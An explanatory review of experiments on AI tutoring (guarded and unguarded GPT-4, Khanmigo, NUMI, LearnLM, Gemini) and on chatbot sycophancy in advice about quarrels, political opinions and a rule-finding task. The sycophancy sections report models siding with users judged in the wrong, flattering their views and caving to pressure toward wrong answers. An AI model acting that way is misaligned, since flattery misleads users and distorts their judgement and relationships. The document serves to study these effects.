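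The four groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the chatbot, how they rated the experience or how demanding they found the tasks. Eleftheriou and colleagues suggest that the best learning tools might lower short-term satisfaction by challenging overconfidence, and they worry that people would abandon a tool that made them feel less capable. Their data don't show a drop in satisfaction, but with only about 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

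### Questioning and explaining before chatbots

Earlier researchers compared the two approaches with human tutors. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Socratic versus Didactic Tutoring* (Rosé, Moore and colleagues, 2001), one tutor taught 20 undergraduates basic electricity through a typed chat. Students often tried to measure a voltage across a closed switch, where there is none. In the Socratic approach, the tutor responded to that mistake with a question, such as whether a switch is a source of electricity or a load that uses it. In the didactic approach, she explained the principle first and then asked fewer open questions.

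Students in the Socratic group improved by about 17 points and those in the didactic group by 11, in roughly the same total time. But the Socratic group's average SAT score happened to be about 200 points higher. When Rosé and colleagues took SAT scores into account, the difference was no longer close to significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence in favour of questions.

*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven larger experiments on physics. In one problem, students had to say whether a light car or a massive truck is subject to the greater force in a head-on collision. (The forces are equal.) Students wrote an answer and then either discussed it with a human or computer tutor or read short lessons covering the same points. The readers revised their answers afterwards, as did most of the tutored students.

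In the first experiment, the students had already studied college physics, and all the groups learned about the same amount. Their average test scores, adjusted for what they knew at the start, were between 76% and 79%. The readers worked for about one hour, students with a human tutor for two, and students with a computer tutor for nearly three. A later experiment added a test a week afterwards and still found no reliable difference.

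The result changed when the comparison group only read. Students who studied a textbook without answering any questions learned no more than students who got no teaching, and students who used a computer tutor outperformed the textbook group by about 1 standard deviation. VanLehn and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier research, where tutoring usually worked better than reading or listening alone, but not better than reading combined with attempts to solve problems. Much of the benefit of being questioned may therefore come from having to produce an answer, which doesn't require a conversation.

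Tutoring helped much more than reading when students who had never taken college physics studied material written for those who had. With material at their own level, beginners did about as well by reading as with a tutor. Unlike a text, a tutor can notice that a student doesn't know a word or a step and supply it.

These findings make the small gain from the fence tutor less surprising. Everyone in that experiment attempted the problems, including the people who got explanations, so the tutor's questions had less to add than if that group had only read. The participants were also beginners who had failed a similar problem, and a conversation seems most likely to help people in that situation.

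### When people accept being questioned

The fence tutor's questions had three features that probably made them easier to accept. First, the tutor asked them after the person had made an attempt. Someone who has just written an equation wants to know what is wrong with it, and a question about the gate helps them find out. The instructors' Socratic chatbot asked its questions while people were still waiting for a first suggestion, so the questions could feel like an obstacle.

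With the tutor's help, 89% of participants who made a mistake corrected at least one. Among people with the same number of correct first attempts, each extra corrected mistake was associated with 0.43 SD less frustration and 0.45 SD more interest. This could partly be because quicker learners corrected more mistakes and enjoyed the session more anyway. But the association fits the researchers' view that people value getting past a mistake, and suggests that a tutor would be much less appealing if its questions kept failing to help.

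The tutor stated the answer after six unsuccessful replies, so students didn't have to either keep guessing or give up. With the student with the poll, a similar assistant would wait for a guess such as 200, ask what happens to the margin of error when the sample doubles, and give the answer, 400, if a few more questions didn't help.

None of these experiments varied the three features separately, so the idea that these features matter is a reasonable guess, not a finding. A researcher could test this guess by having the same tutor ask its questions before people attempt the problem, or never give the answer. The fence tutor also started a conversation after every mistake, and people had to complete it to finish the session. In a school trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, students had to open the chat themselves, and they used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes.

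## Classroom trials of tutoring systems

Students bypassed the teaching in educational software long before chatbots. In the 1990s, schools began to use programs that tracked each step of a student's work on a problem and offered hints on request. The hints usually came in a fixed sequence. For a geometry problem, the first might name a rule, the next explain how to apply it, and the last would give the answer. A student could click through them all in a few seconds without reading any, which researchers call *hint abuse*. Other students kept guessing when a hint would have helped.

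In 2007, the learning researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven analysed the assistance dilemma, the question of when to give students help and when to withhold it. Help saves time and gets students past steps they couldn't manage alone, but it can also replace the thinking that an exercise is meant to practise. For example, removing the last hint, which gives the answer, would stop students from clicking through to it, but would also leave those who were truly stuck unable to continue. Koedinger and Aleven argued that no theory could yet predict how much help was best for a given student and problem.

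The programs still worked fairly well on average. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review put their benefit at 0.76 SD compared with no tutoring, close to the 0.79 SD it found for human tutors. Kulik and Fletcher's 2016 meta-analysis of 50 evaluations found a median gain of 0.66 SD over ordinary teaching, but gains were much smaller on standardised tests than on tests that teachers or researchers had written for the evaluation. Field experiments with maths practice software generally find gains of only 0.05 to 0.20 SD, according to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026). A tutor based on a language model therefore has to beat a fairly good older technology, and how well it appears to do will depend partly on which test is used.

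### GPT-4 with and without guardrails

The older programs could only display hints written in advance. Students can discuss their own mistakes with a language model, but they can also just ask it for the answer, which makes hint abuse easier.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 students in high school maths classes in Turkey. In each session, students practised some problems and then took an exam without notes or AI. During practice, one group used GPT Base, a chat interface similar to ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had the same model but included input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The third group had only their notes and textbook.

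| Compared with notes and textbook | Practice problems | Exam alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are percentages of the textbook group's average score. If that group had averaged 30 marks out of 100 in both the practice session and the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and the GPT Tutor group would have averaged about 68 in practice and 30 in the exam.

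The guarded tutor prevented the harm, but its students learned no more than students with a textbook, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them answers. This is hard to believe, because students must have got a lot of help to score that high in practice. Perhaps the hints took them through so many steps that they had little left to work out.

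The comparison between the two chatbots doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers. GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, whereas GPT Tutor's instructions included the solutions. Some of the harm from GPT Base may therefore have come from bad explanations, which would be less of a problem with current models.

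Students who used either chatbot also overestimated what they had learned. PsyPost reports that those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. Their opinions still ranked the two chatbots correctly. A developer who trained a model on these opinions would have favoured the tutor that withheld answers, which is the opposite of what the critics' first step predicts, but would also have wrongly concluded that the tutor was better than a textbook.

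### A tutor that students seldom asked

Oreopoulos and Low studied a guarded tutor over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students who were behind in maths spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, an online platform that matched exercises to each student's level. The platform's AI tutor, Khanmigo, was available throughout and gave hints and guiding questions instead of answers when students asked for help. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to use the platform. The other grades continued with their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 schools included other practice software without an AI tutor.

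The program raised scores on a standardised maths test by about 0.06 SD per school year. The gain was only 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be due to chance. It was 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. That is still good value at roughly $15 per student per year.

The trial can't isolate Khanmigo's contribution, because the students who had it also had Khan Academy's exercises. Oreopoulos and Low therefore compared the gains with earlier estimates for the same platform without AI. In those estimates, the gain per hour of practice was 0.0047 SD on average and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used the time best. Students in the second year of the trial practised for about 10.8 hours, so the expected gain from the exercises alone would be between 0.05 and 0.09 SD. The actual gain falls inside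 that range, so the exercises alone could account for it. However, its margin of error runs from almost zero to 0.16 SD, so a modest contribution from Khanmigo is also possible.

Among the students in the program, those who mastered more skills per week improved more on the test. Those who chatted more with Khanmigo didn't improve more once the researchers held the number of mastered skills constant. But if Khanmigo helped students at all, it would probably do so by helping them master skills, and holding those constant hides that benefit.

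The records of what students did are more informative. Of the 563 students with matched records in the second year, 96% tried Khanmigo. But the median student did not use it on two out of three practice days, and used it in only 17% of sessions with a mistake. Once a conversation about a mistake had started, the student typically sent three messages.

| Type of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
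| An answer to Khanmigo's question, without explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off topic, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Oreopoulos and Low call the most common type of message a *bare answer* and point out that it is ambiguous. Typing a number may be a way to finish the conversation with minimal effort, but it is also what a Socratic tutor asks for. Suppose a tutor tells the student with the poll that a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of ten points and asks what the margin would be with 200. The reply "7" could be a lucky guess or the result of careful work with square roots. So the 14.5% probably understates how often students were thinking. It better measures how often they put a question or a line of reasoning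 into words.

Some students saw no reason to continue after a mistake. One told Khanmigo to just give the answer because the problem was already marked wrong. That makes sense if the aim is to finish the exercise. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for "a keen, engaged student", but that most students don't use it that way.

### Khan Academy's reply

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, argues in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the most important figure is a gain of 0.14 SD among students who took part for the whole second year. The main results also counted the roughly two in five students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions by the end. Khan says the researchers got the higher figure by isolating the students who stayed.

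The 0.14 SD estimate is the gain for the whole group, 0.084 SD, divided by the share of the time that students spent in the program, about 0.6. Comparing only the students who stayed would have been misleading, because students left when they did well and the comparison would have missed those the program had helped. The division assumes that the program stopped helping students as soon as they left. If they kept some of the benefit, 0.14 SD is too high.

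Khan's argument about the comparison group is stronger. Most students in that group used competing software, so the trial measured Khan Academy's advantage over those products, not its total benefit. This is a reason to think well of the platform, but it doesn't show that the AI tutor helped.

Khan accepts that students rarely used Khanmigo, and blames this on their reluctance to seek help and on an interface that provided it only when they asked. Khan Academy has since redesigned the platform to make the tutor part of practice. Getting students to use it more may still be difficult. In January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students used it. The later redesign is a larger change, so it may increase use.

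### A tutor that started the conversation

Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a more insistent tutor in the same district. More than 6,000 students used a maths program called NUMI for one class period and took a four-question test without it about a week later. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI tutor in the program. After a student's first mistake, the tutor began walking them through the problem step by step. After later mistakes, the program alternated between walking them through the problem and showing them the solution. Students without the tutor saw a worked solution after every mistake.

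This comparison is unusually fair because everyone had the same videos and exercises and got some explanation. FutureEd notes that a student can easily skim a worked solution without finding out what went wrong, which is harder to do with a walkthrough.

The researchers also varied the incentive to learn from the help. They required a random half of the students, both with and without the tutor, to get three answers in a row right before moving on. The rest could move on more freely. Copying a solution would do little to help a student meet the requirement, because the next problem was a new one.

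Students who had this tutor under the three-in-a-row rule went through 2.3 walkthroughs on average, and 42% typed at least one substantial message about the maths. After a mistake, students with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next problem right than students under the same rule without it. But they took nearly three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer and got through fewer problems.

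The benefit a week later was small. Under the rule, students with the tutor got the test question on their first exercise right 40.2% of the time, compared with 37.0% without it. There was almost no difference on a question about a topic they hadn't practised, which suggests that the tutor improved learning and not just general test performance. However, the three-point gain narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065), and the researchers picked this question out of several as the clearest comparison. The gain is still sizeable for a single class period, since practising the topic at all raised scores by only about four points. Among students who could move on freely, the tutor made almost no difference.

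Oreopoulos and colleagues describe the aim as *productive friction*. With too little friction, students guess or use the AI to get answers, and with too much, they spend the whole period on a few problems. The extra minutes after each mistake seem to have been at least partly productive, but they caused students to miss some of the later material.

### Three trials with larger gains

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with active classes. Over two weeks, 194 physics students at Harvard learned one topic in an active class and another outside class from an AI tutor designed for the course. Half used the tutor for surface tension and half for fluid flow. On tests straight after each lesson, students gained about twice as much from the tutor, and they typically needed less time. The active classes were a strong alternative. Students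 had learned more from this kind of class than from polished lectures in the earlier Harvard experiment, and Miller called the course "very, very well taught" in Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024).

The tutor revealed solutions one step at a time, but it may have succeeded for other reasons. Students could also set their own pace and get feedback on their own work, which an instructor can't offer everyone in a full classroom. Kestin and colleagues recommend using this kind of tutor to introduce new material, so that classes can focus on advanced problem-solving and group work. They don't show that it would help students with those harder tasks, or that the advantage lasted beyond the day.

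*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British maths platform, ran with 165 students aged 13 to 15. When a student got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform either showed a pre-written hint about the likely misconception or opened a chat. The researchers randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a model that Google had trained for teaching and told to ask Socratic questions without revealing the answer. A human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it.

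| | Same question, second attempt | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Chatting gave students a huge advantage on the question they had just discussed, but a much smaller one on a new topic. Only the second result is a useful measure of learning. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors was promising but uncertain, at 5.5 percentage points with an uncertainty range of −1.4 to 12.4. Its ten-point lead over the hints is much clearer.

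Besides checking facts, the supervisors adjusted the pace of conversations to avoid exasperating students. They approved about three quarters of LearnLM's messages, and 44% of their edits were for pace, which amounts to about one message in nine. One supervisor described LearnLM trying to dig deeper after a student had got the answer and was thinking, "Can I go now?" The trial therefore tested Socratic questions with a person on hand to stop them, and an unsupervised tutor might have lost more students' attention.

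The third trial was much larger. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, reports results for 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Over eight weeks, 48 classes were randomly assigned either to have ordinary maths lessons or to use Gemini's Guided Learning mode for half of their maths lessons. In the Gemini classes, teachers introduced each topic and wrote the opening prompts. Students then worked with Gemini in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes, and the class discussed what they had learned.

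Classes with Gemini scored 0.258 SD higher on the final tests, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Lessons ended on 5 December 2025 and the AEA RCT Registry gives 10 December as the end of data collection, so students took the final tests within days of their last lessons.

About 76% of Gemini's messages asked guiding questions and 2% gave direct solutions. Students couldn't turn off Guided Learning, and they seem to have adapted to it. In the first week, a quarter of the messages came from conversations in which students mainly wanted answers. By late November, that share had fallen to 1%, though it rose to 6% in the last few days. Teachers described students rushing to class and asking for more time with Gemini. Part of this enthusiasm may have been for the tablets and computers, which the other classes didn't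 get.

The average gain also combines very different results across grades. Grade 8 students gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 students did slightly worse than those in ordinary lessons (−0.08 SD). The grade 7 loss is uncertain because the trial had only 16 grade 7 classes, but there is no sign that Gemini helped these students.

### Why the results differ

| Tutor | Who starts the conversation | Answers withheld | Comparison | Time before the test | Effect on the unaided test |
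|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base, Turkey | Student | No | Notes and textbook | None | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor, Turkey | Student | Yes | Notes and textbook | None | About zero |
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Student | Yes | Other remedial practice | End of term | 0.06–0.08 SD a year, probably from the exercises |
| NUMI, Tennessee | Tutor, after a mistake | At first | Same program with worked solutions | One week | About 3 points under the three-in-a-row rule |
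| Physics tutor, Harvard | The set lesson | One step at a time | Active class | None | Gains about twice as large |
| LearnLM, UK | Tutor, after a mistake | Yes | Pre-written hints | Until the next topic | About 10 points |
| Guided Learning, Sierra Leone | Teacher | Mostly | Ordinary lessons | Days | 0.26 SD |

Withholding answers doesn't explain why some tutors succeeded and others didn't, because nearly all of them did it. Khanmigo and Guided Learning both withheld answers, with very different results, and Eedi's pre-written hints didn't give the answer either. The clearest evidence for withholding is that GPT Tutor avoided the harm GPT Base caused, but when students see the answer may matter more than whether they see it. Students with GPT Base could get an answer instead of attempting the problem. Students who used NUMI without the tutor saw full solutions only after an attempt, and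 a week later they were at most a few points behind those with walkthroughs.

A trial of an AI assistant for human tutors gives some indirect evidence that asking questions helps students learn. Oreopoulos and colleagues report that tutors who received the assistant's suggestions asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. Their students were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and students of the least experienced tutors gained the most. But the suggestions may also have improved the tutoring in other ways.

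The results fit better with the idea that someone other than the student has to start the conversation. In every trial where the AI tutor seems to have helped, the tutor, the teacher or the set lesson started it. Khanmigo depended on students to ask, and most of them didn't. The study modes in ordinary chatbots have the same weakness, since students have to turn them on. But GPT Tutor's students evidently used it a lot and still learned nothing extra, so use alone isn't enough. None of these trials randomly assigned who started the conversation, though a company like Khan Academy could run that experiment fairly easily.

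Extra practice is the most likely explanation for the gains in Tennessee over two years. It may also have contributed in Ghana, where Oreopoulos and Low report gains of about 0.36 SD from two sessions a week with a maths tutor on WhatsApp. It can't explain the Harvard result, because those students spent less time with the tutor than in class. The classes in Sierra Leone used Gemini during their normal maths lessons, so they didn't get more hours either, though they may have spent more of each lesson working on problems.

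NUMI directly tests whether more practice helps. Without the AI tutor, the three-in-a-row rule made students attempt 4.6 more problems in the first exercise and raised the share who got three in a row right by 29 percentage points, but it didn't improve their scores a week later. Some students may have reached three in a row through luck or familiarity with similar problems. Which problems they practise may matter more than how many. The Hechinger Report describes an experiment with an AI tutor for programming in which matching the difficulty of the problems to each student seemed to improve results.

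The comparison groups and tests probably account for much of the rest. In Sierra Leone, Gemini was compared with ordinary classes whose average score hardly changed between the first test and the last (0.01 SD), whereas Khan Academy was compared with similar software. The Tennessee trial also used a general standardised test, while the Harvard test covered only the lesson students had just finished. Kulik and Fletcher found with older software that this difference alone can turn a large effect into a small one. Khanmigo was also the only tutor in the table that outsiders evaluated. The others came from the researchers' own teams or from companies that helped run the trials.

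Students who are behind may be the hardest for these tutoring systems to help. In Sierra Leone, students who started one standard deviation (SD) above average gained about 0.45 SD, while those who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. The students who seldom asked Khanmigo for help were all in remedial classes. A student who doesn't understand a problem may not know what to ask or how to answer a guiding question about it. Teachers in Sierra Leone helped students with what to ask by writing the opening prompts, but a student using a chatbot at home has to manage both the asking and the answering alone.

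## Experiments on judgement and decisions

An exam may show a student what they failed to learn by letting a chatbot do the maths, but someone who asks a chatbot whether they owe their sister an apology will probably never have their decision tested in this way. Researchers who study judgement therefore need another standard, such as a puzzle with a right answer or outsiders' verdict on a quarrel. Most of their experiments compare assistants that agree with people and assistants that challenge them. These experiments only partly address the critics' concern that assistants ask too few questions, because an assistant can challenge someone without asking a question.

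### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The researchers tested a version of GPT-4o older than the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, so that update didn't start the problem.

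They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or said they were in the wrong. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

| Effect of approval, in points on a 1–7 scale | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, repeated (801) | Own conflict (800) |
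|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also wrote to the other person in the imagined dispute. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Yet people rated the approving replies higher. Claude's users likewise gave higher ratings when Claude made their judgements for them.

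The comparison is extreme, though. Cheng and colleagues told the disapproving GPT-4o to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to their 2025 preprint. A good adviser wouldn't begin that way, and it is a little surprising that people rated eight rounds of it only about half a point lower. The researchers had no neutral version because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. So the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from approval making people stubborn and how much from disapproval making them sorry.

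The real conflicts also had no outside verdict on who was right, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous ones, so some of the people who became surer that they were right may have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence of bad judgement, if one accepts the forum's verdicts.

In an exploratory analysis, the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. An assistant could correct this by asking, for example, "How would your sister describe what happened?" or by suggesting what the sister might have felt. Nobody has compared the two approaches in this setting.

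In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the same reply lower if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people, one of them lasting three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave people emotional support straight away, but over time it made dealing with other people feel like more work. When the researchers let people choose between response styles, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because it gave better advice. A thumbs-up from these users would show the developer that they felt understood, but not how the AI affected their friendships.

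### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, three groups briefly discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated the first group's views, questioned the second group's beliefs and offered other perspectives, and had no special instructions for the third. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used other topics, such as abortion and immigration.

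The effects on opinion were small. According to Iyer's *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025), the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the questioning one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, so the harm from a chatbot instructed to flatter people doesn't necessarily occur with an ordinary one.

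People's opinions of the chatbots differed much more clearly. They preferred the validating chatbot, chose it when they could, and considered it unbiased, but they thought the questioning chatbot was highly biased. A developer who used fairness ratings to try to reduce flattery would have ended up favoring the chatbot instructed to take the user's side.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing an assistant that asks challenging questions, and people disliked the chatbot. But it always took the opposing side, because it was designed to move people away from whatever they believed. Someone who supports gun control might reasonably call that biased, even if the chatbot only asked questions.

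The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy by having some chatbots give facts and others only agree or disagree. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. How much people enjoyed the conversation depended mostly on whether the chatbot validated them. A friendly chatbot that gave facts from both sides might therefore keep much of its approval without pushing people to extremes.

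None of this shows that anyone's opinion became more or less accurate, because there are no agreed correct answers on gun control to check opinions against. A person can also be too uncertain.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found the same dislike of a challenging assistant but little sign that the agreeable ones did harm. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no extra instructions. When the researchers repeatedly pushed each version towards a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no extra instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

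In one study, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. In another, 198 people drafted two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But the version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails, which another AI model graded. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than those who talked to the ordinary one.

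With about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a moderate effect. The wrong-headphones scenario also gave the assistant little to be sycophantic about. Still, their results count against the idea that more flattery always brings more approval, because people didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary model. A developer seeking higher ratings would have had a reason to avoid the accuracy-first instructions, but no reason to add flattery.

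### Finding a hidden rule

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) used a task with a right answer. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule that produced them. It then showed two more sequences, and people could revise their guess each time. The rule was only that all three numbers had to be even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two.

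Their theory is that an agreeable chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational person through its choice of examples. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing an example *d* is

*p*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*)

Suppose someone is 60% sure of the "up by two" rule and thinks there is a 40% chance that any even numbers will do, and that one in ten random even sequences goes up by two. A sequence such as 8, 10, 12 is then ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. If the person takes it for a random example, their odds for the narrow rule go from 60:40 to 600:40, or 94%. A second example like it makes them over 99% sure. But they have learned nothing, because the chatbot picked both examples to fit their guess. A random example from the true rule would have exposed the mistake nine times out of ten.

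Batista and Griffiths prove that such a chatbot does not change the average belief if people state each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. In this example, 60% of people state the narrow rule, and the chatbot's next sequence makes them 93.75% sure of it. The other 40% say "any even numbers" and get a random even sequence, which leads nine in ten of them to rule out the narrow rule and makes the rest 93.75% sure of it. Each person becomes surer, but the group gets no closer to the truth, because the average belief in the narrow rule is still 0.6 × 0.9375 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9375 = 0.6.

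The experiment had 557 participants, whom the researchers randomly assigned to five versions of the chatbot.

| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to praise the user's thinking | 11.8% | – |
| Sequences that confirmed the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

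People using the ordinary chatbot found the rule about as rarely as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Those whose chatbot praised them did no worse than those using the ordinary one, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the compliments. People found the rule about twice as often when the chatbot ignored their guess and showed them random examples as when it contradicted them, so independent evidence seems to have helped more than disagreement.

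Even with random examples, 70% of people failed. Of this group, 16% left before giving a final confidence rating, perhaps because they were discouraged, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The paper reports no ratings of the chatbots, so it can't show whether people preferred the ones that misled them. The experiment was also a five-minute game with nothing at stake, and people may hold their political or personal beliefs differently.

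Batista and Griffiths suggest several reasons why GPT-5.1 confirmed people's guesses. One is its training on ratings. Another is that the model treated a stated guess as a request for examples of it, and giving examples would often be the helpful response. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### An assistant can ask questions and still flatter

Training an assistant to ask more questions might not reduce sycophancy, because questions can be sycophantic too. "What gave you such a good idea?" flatters the user, and "What else has your sister done to upset you?" gathers information from only one side. An assistant could ask ten questions like these and leave the user more convinced than if it had just said "yes, you were right."

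Batista and Griffiths' theory applies to questions too. A question that prompts people to look for evidence supporting their guess has the same fault as an example that confirms it. Asking "Which sequence would prove you wrong?" might have helped the study's participants, but no version of the chatbot asked it.

A working paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in Fortune (2026), found that a chatbot is less sycophantic if it first turns the user's statement into a question. For example, "A four-day week should be standard" would become "Should a four-day week be standard?" The chatbot then answers the question itself, so this might make it more honest without giving the user any practice at thinking.

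To separate the effect of agreeing with users from the effect of asking them questions, a researcher would need four versions of one assistant: agreeable and mostly asking, agreeable and mostly answering, impartial and mostly asking, and impartial and mostly answering. None of the experiments above did this. Their results are good evidence that people often reward agreement, but they provide little evidence about whether people would penalise an impartial question.

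### Making people think before they see the answer

Before ChatGPT existed, interface researchers were already trying to reduce *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI's recommendation even when it is wrong. A *cognitive forcing* design tries to keep people from agreeing too quickly. It might make them wait for the recommendation, ask for it, or commit to their own decision before seeing it. In the poll example, the campaign worker would have to type a number before "about 400" appeared.

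*To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such designs reduced over-reliance, but that people least liked the ones that reduced it most. This finding is close to the critics' first step, although the designs mostly imposed a procedure rather than asking about the problem itself. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) also notes that people often describe such designs as harder and less appealing.

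Two years later, Danry and colleagues tested an AI that helped people judge whether arguments were logically valid. It either explained its reasoning or framed the explanation as a question. Suppose someone argues that a four-day week makes people more productive because workers at one firm were happier after it adopted one. The AI could explain that being happier doesn't mean getting more done, or it could ask, "If people are happier, does it follow that they get more done?" People who got questions were better at spotting invalid arguments than people who got explanations. The study is useful because it compares asking with telling, which the experiments on sycophancy didn't do.

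Both are early results from simple tasks in which an AI commented on one item at a time. In later experiments with chatbots, the benefits of friction were more consistent than people's dislike of it. Eleftheriou and colleagues found that hints helped people with a puzzle without a significant drop in their ratings, and people in Asher and colleagues' experiment liked the tutor that questioned them.

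A much larger experiment than Eleftheriou's did find a drop. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write two professional briefs with an AI. For the first brief, about half of them used a version that responded to each request by generating a set of controls, which people used to specify what the brief should achieve and how to divide up the work. The AI wrote only after this step. The controls serve as clarifying questions, but they also make people plan.

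People who used the controls produced better briefs, but they rated the AI as less helpful and found the work more mentally demanding. Everyone had the ordinary version for the second brief. Those who had used the controls still wrote better briefs and gave the AI clearer goals, and there was some evidence that they remembered more about the topics three days later.

Clarifying questions improved the result here, but people still rated the AI lower. This complicates the idea that users will approve of a good question because it immediately leads to a better answer. They gave their ratings right after finishing, when they knew how much effort the brief had taken but probably not how it compared with other people's. In Wu and colleagues' writing study, by contrast, people were more satisfied with an assistant trained to ask useful questions, and they finished sooner. Ratings may depend more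 on saving people time than on improving their work.

People had the AI for both briefs, so a better second brief shows that they had become better at using it, not that they could write a better one alone. The recall test comes closest to testing people unaided, but remembering a topic is a modest part of judgement. Kewenig and colleagues also measured many things without registering their analysis in advance, which makes chance findings more likely.

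They cite two other studies in which the timing of the AI's help mattered. In one, students who had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without it. In the other, people with enough time produced better work, and remembered more of the material, if they started without the AI. But they also cite an experiment in which people who practised writing cover letters with AI-written examples made less effort, yet later wrote better letters unaided than people who had feedback from human editors, which suggests that a good example can teach more than some kinds of effort.

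### Questions in writing and design tools

Two further projects in 2026 built working tools that ask questions, but their evidence is mostly opinion. Hugenroth and colleagues' Critical Inker checks the logic of an essay after the writer finishes a draft. One version marks each flaw and explains it. The other is a Socratic chatbot that discusses one passage at a time and adds a reminder to the text only after the writer has stated the problem.

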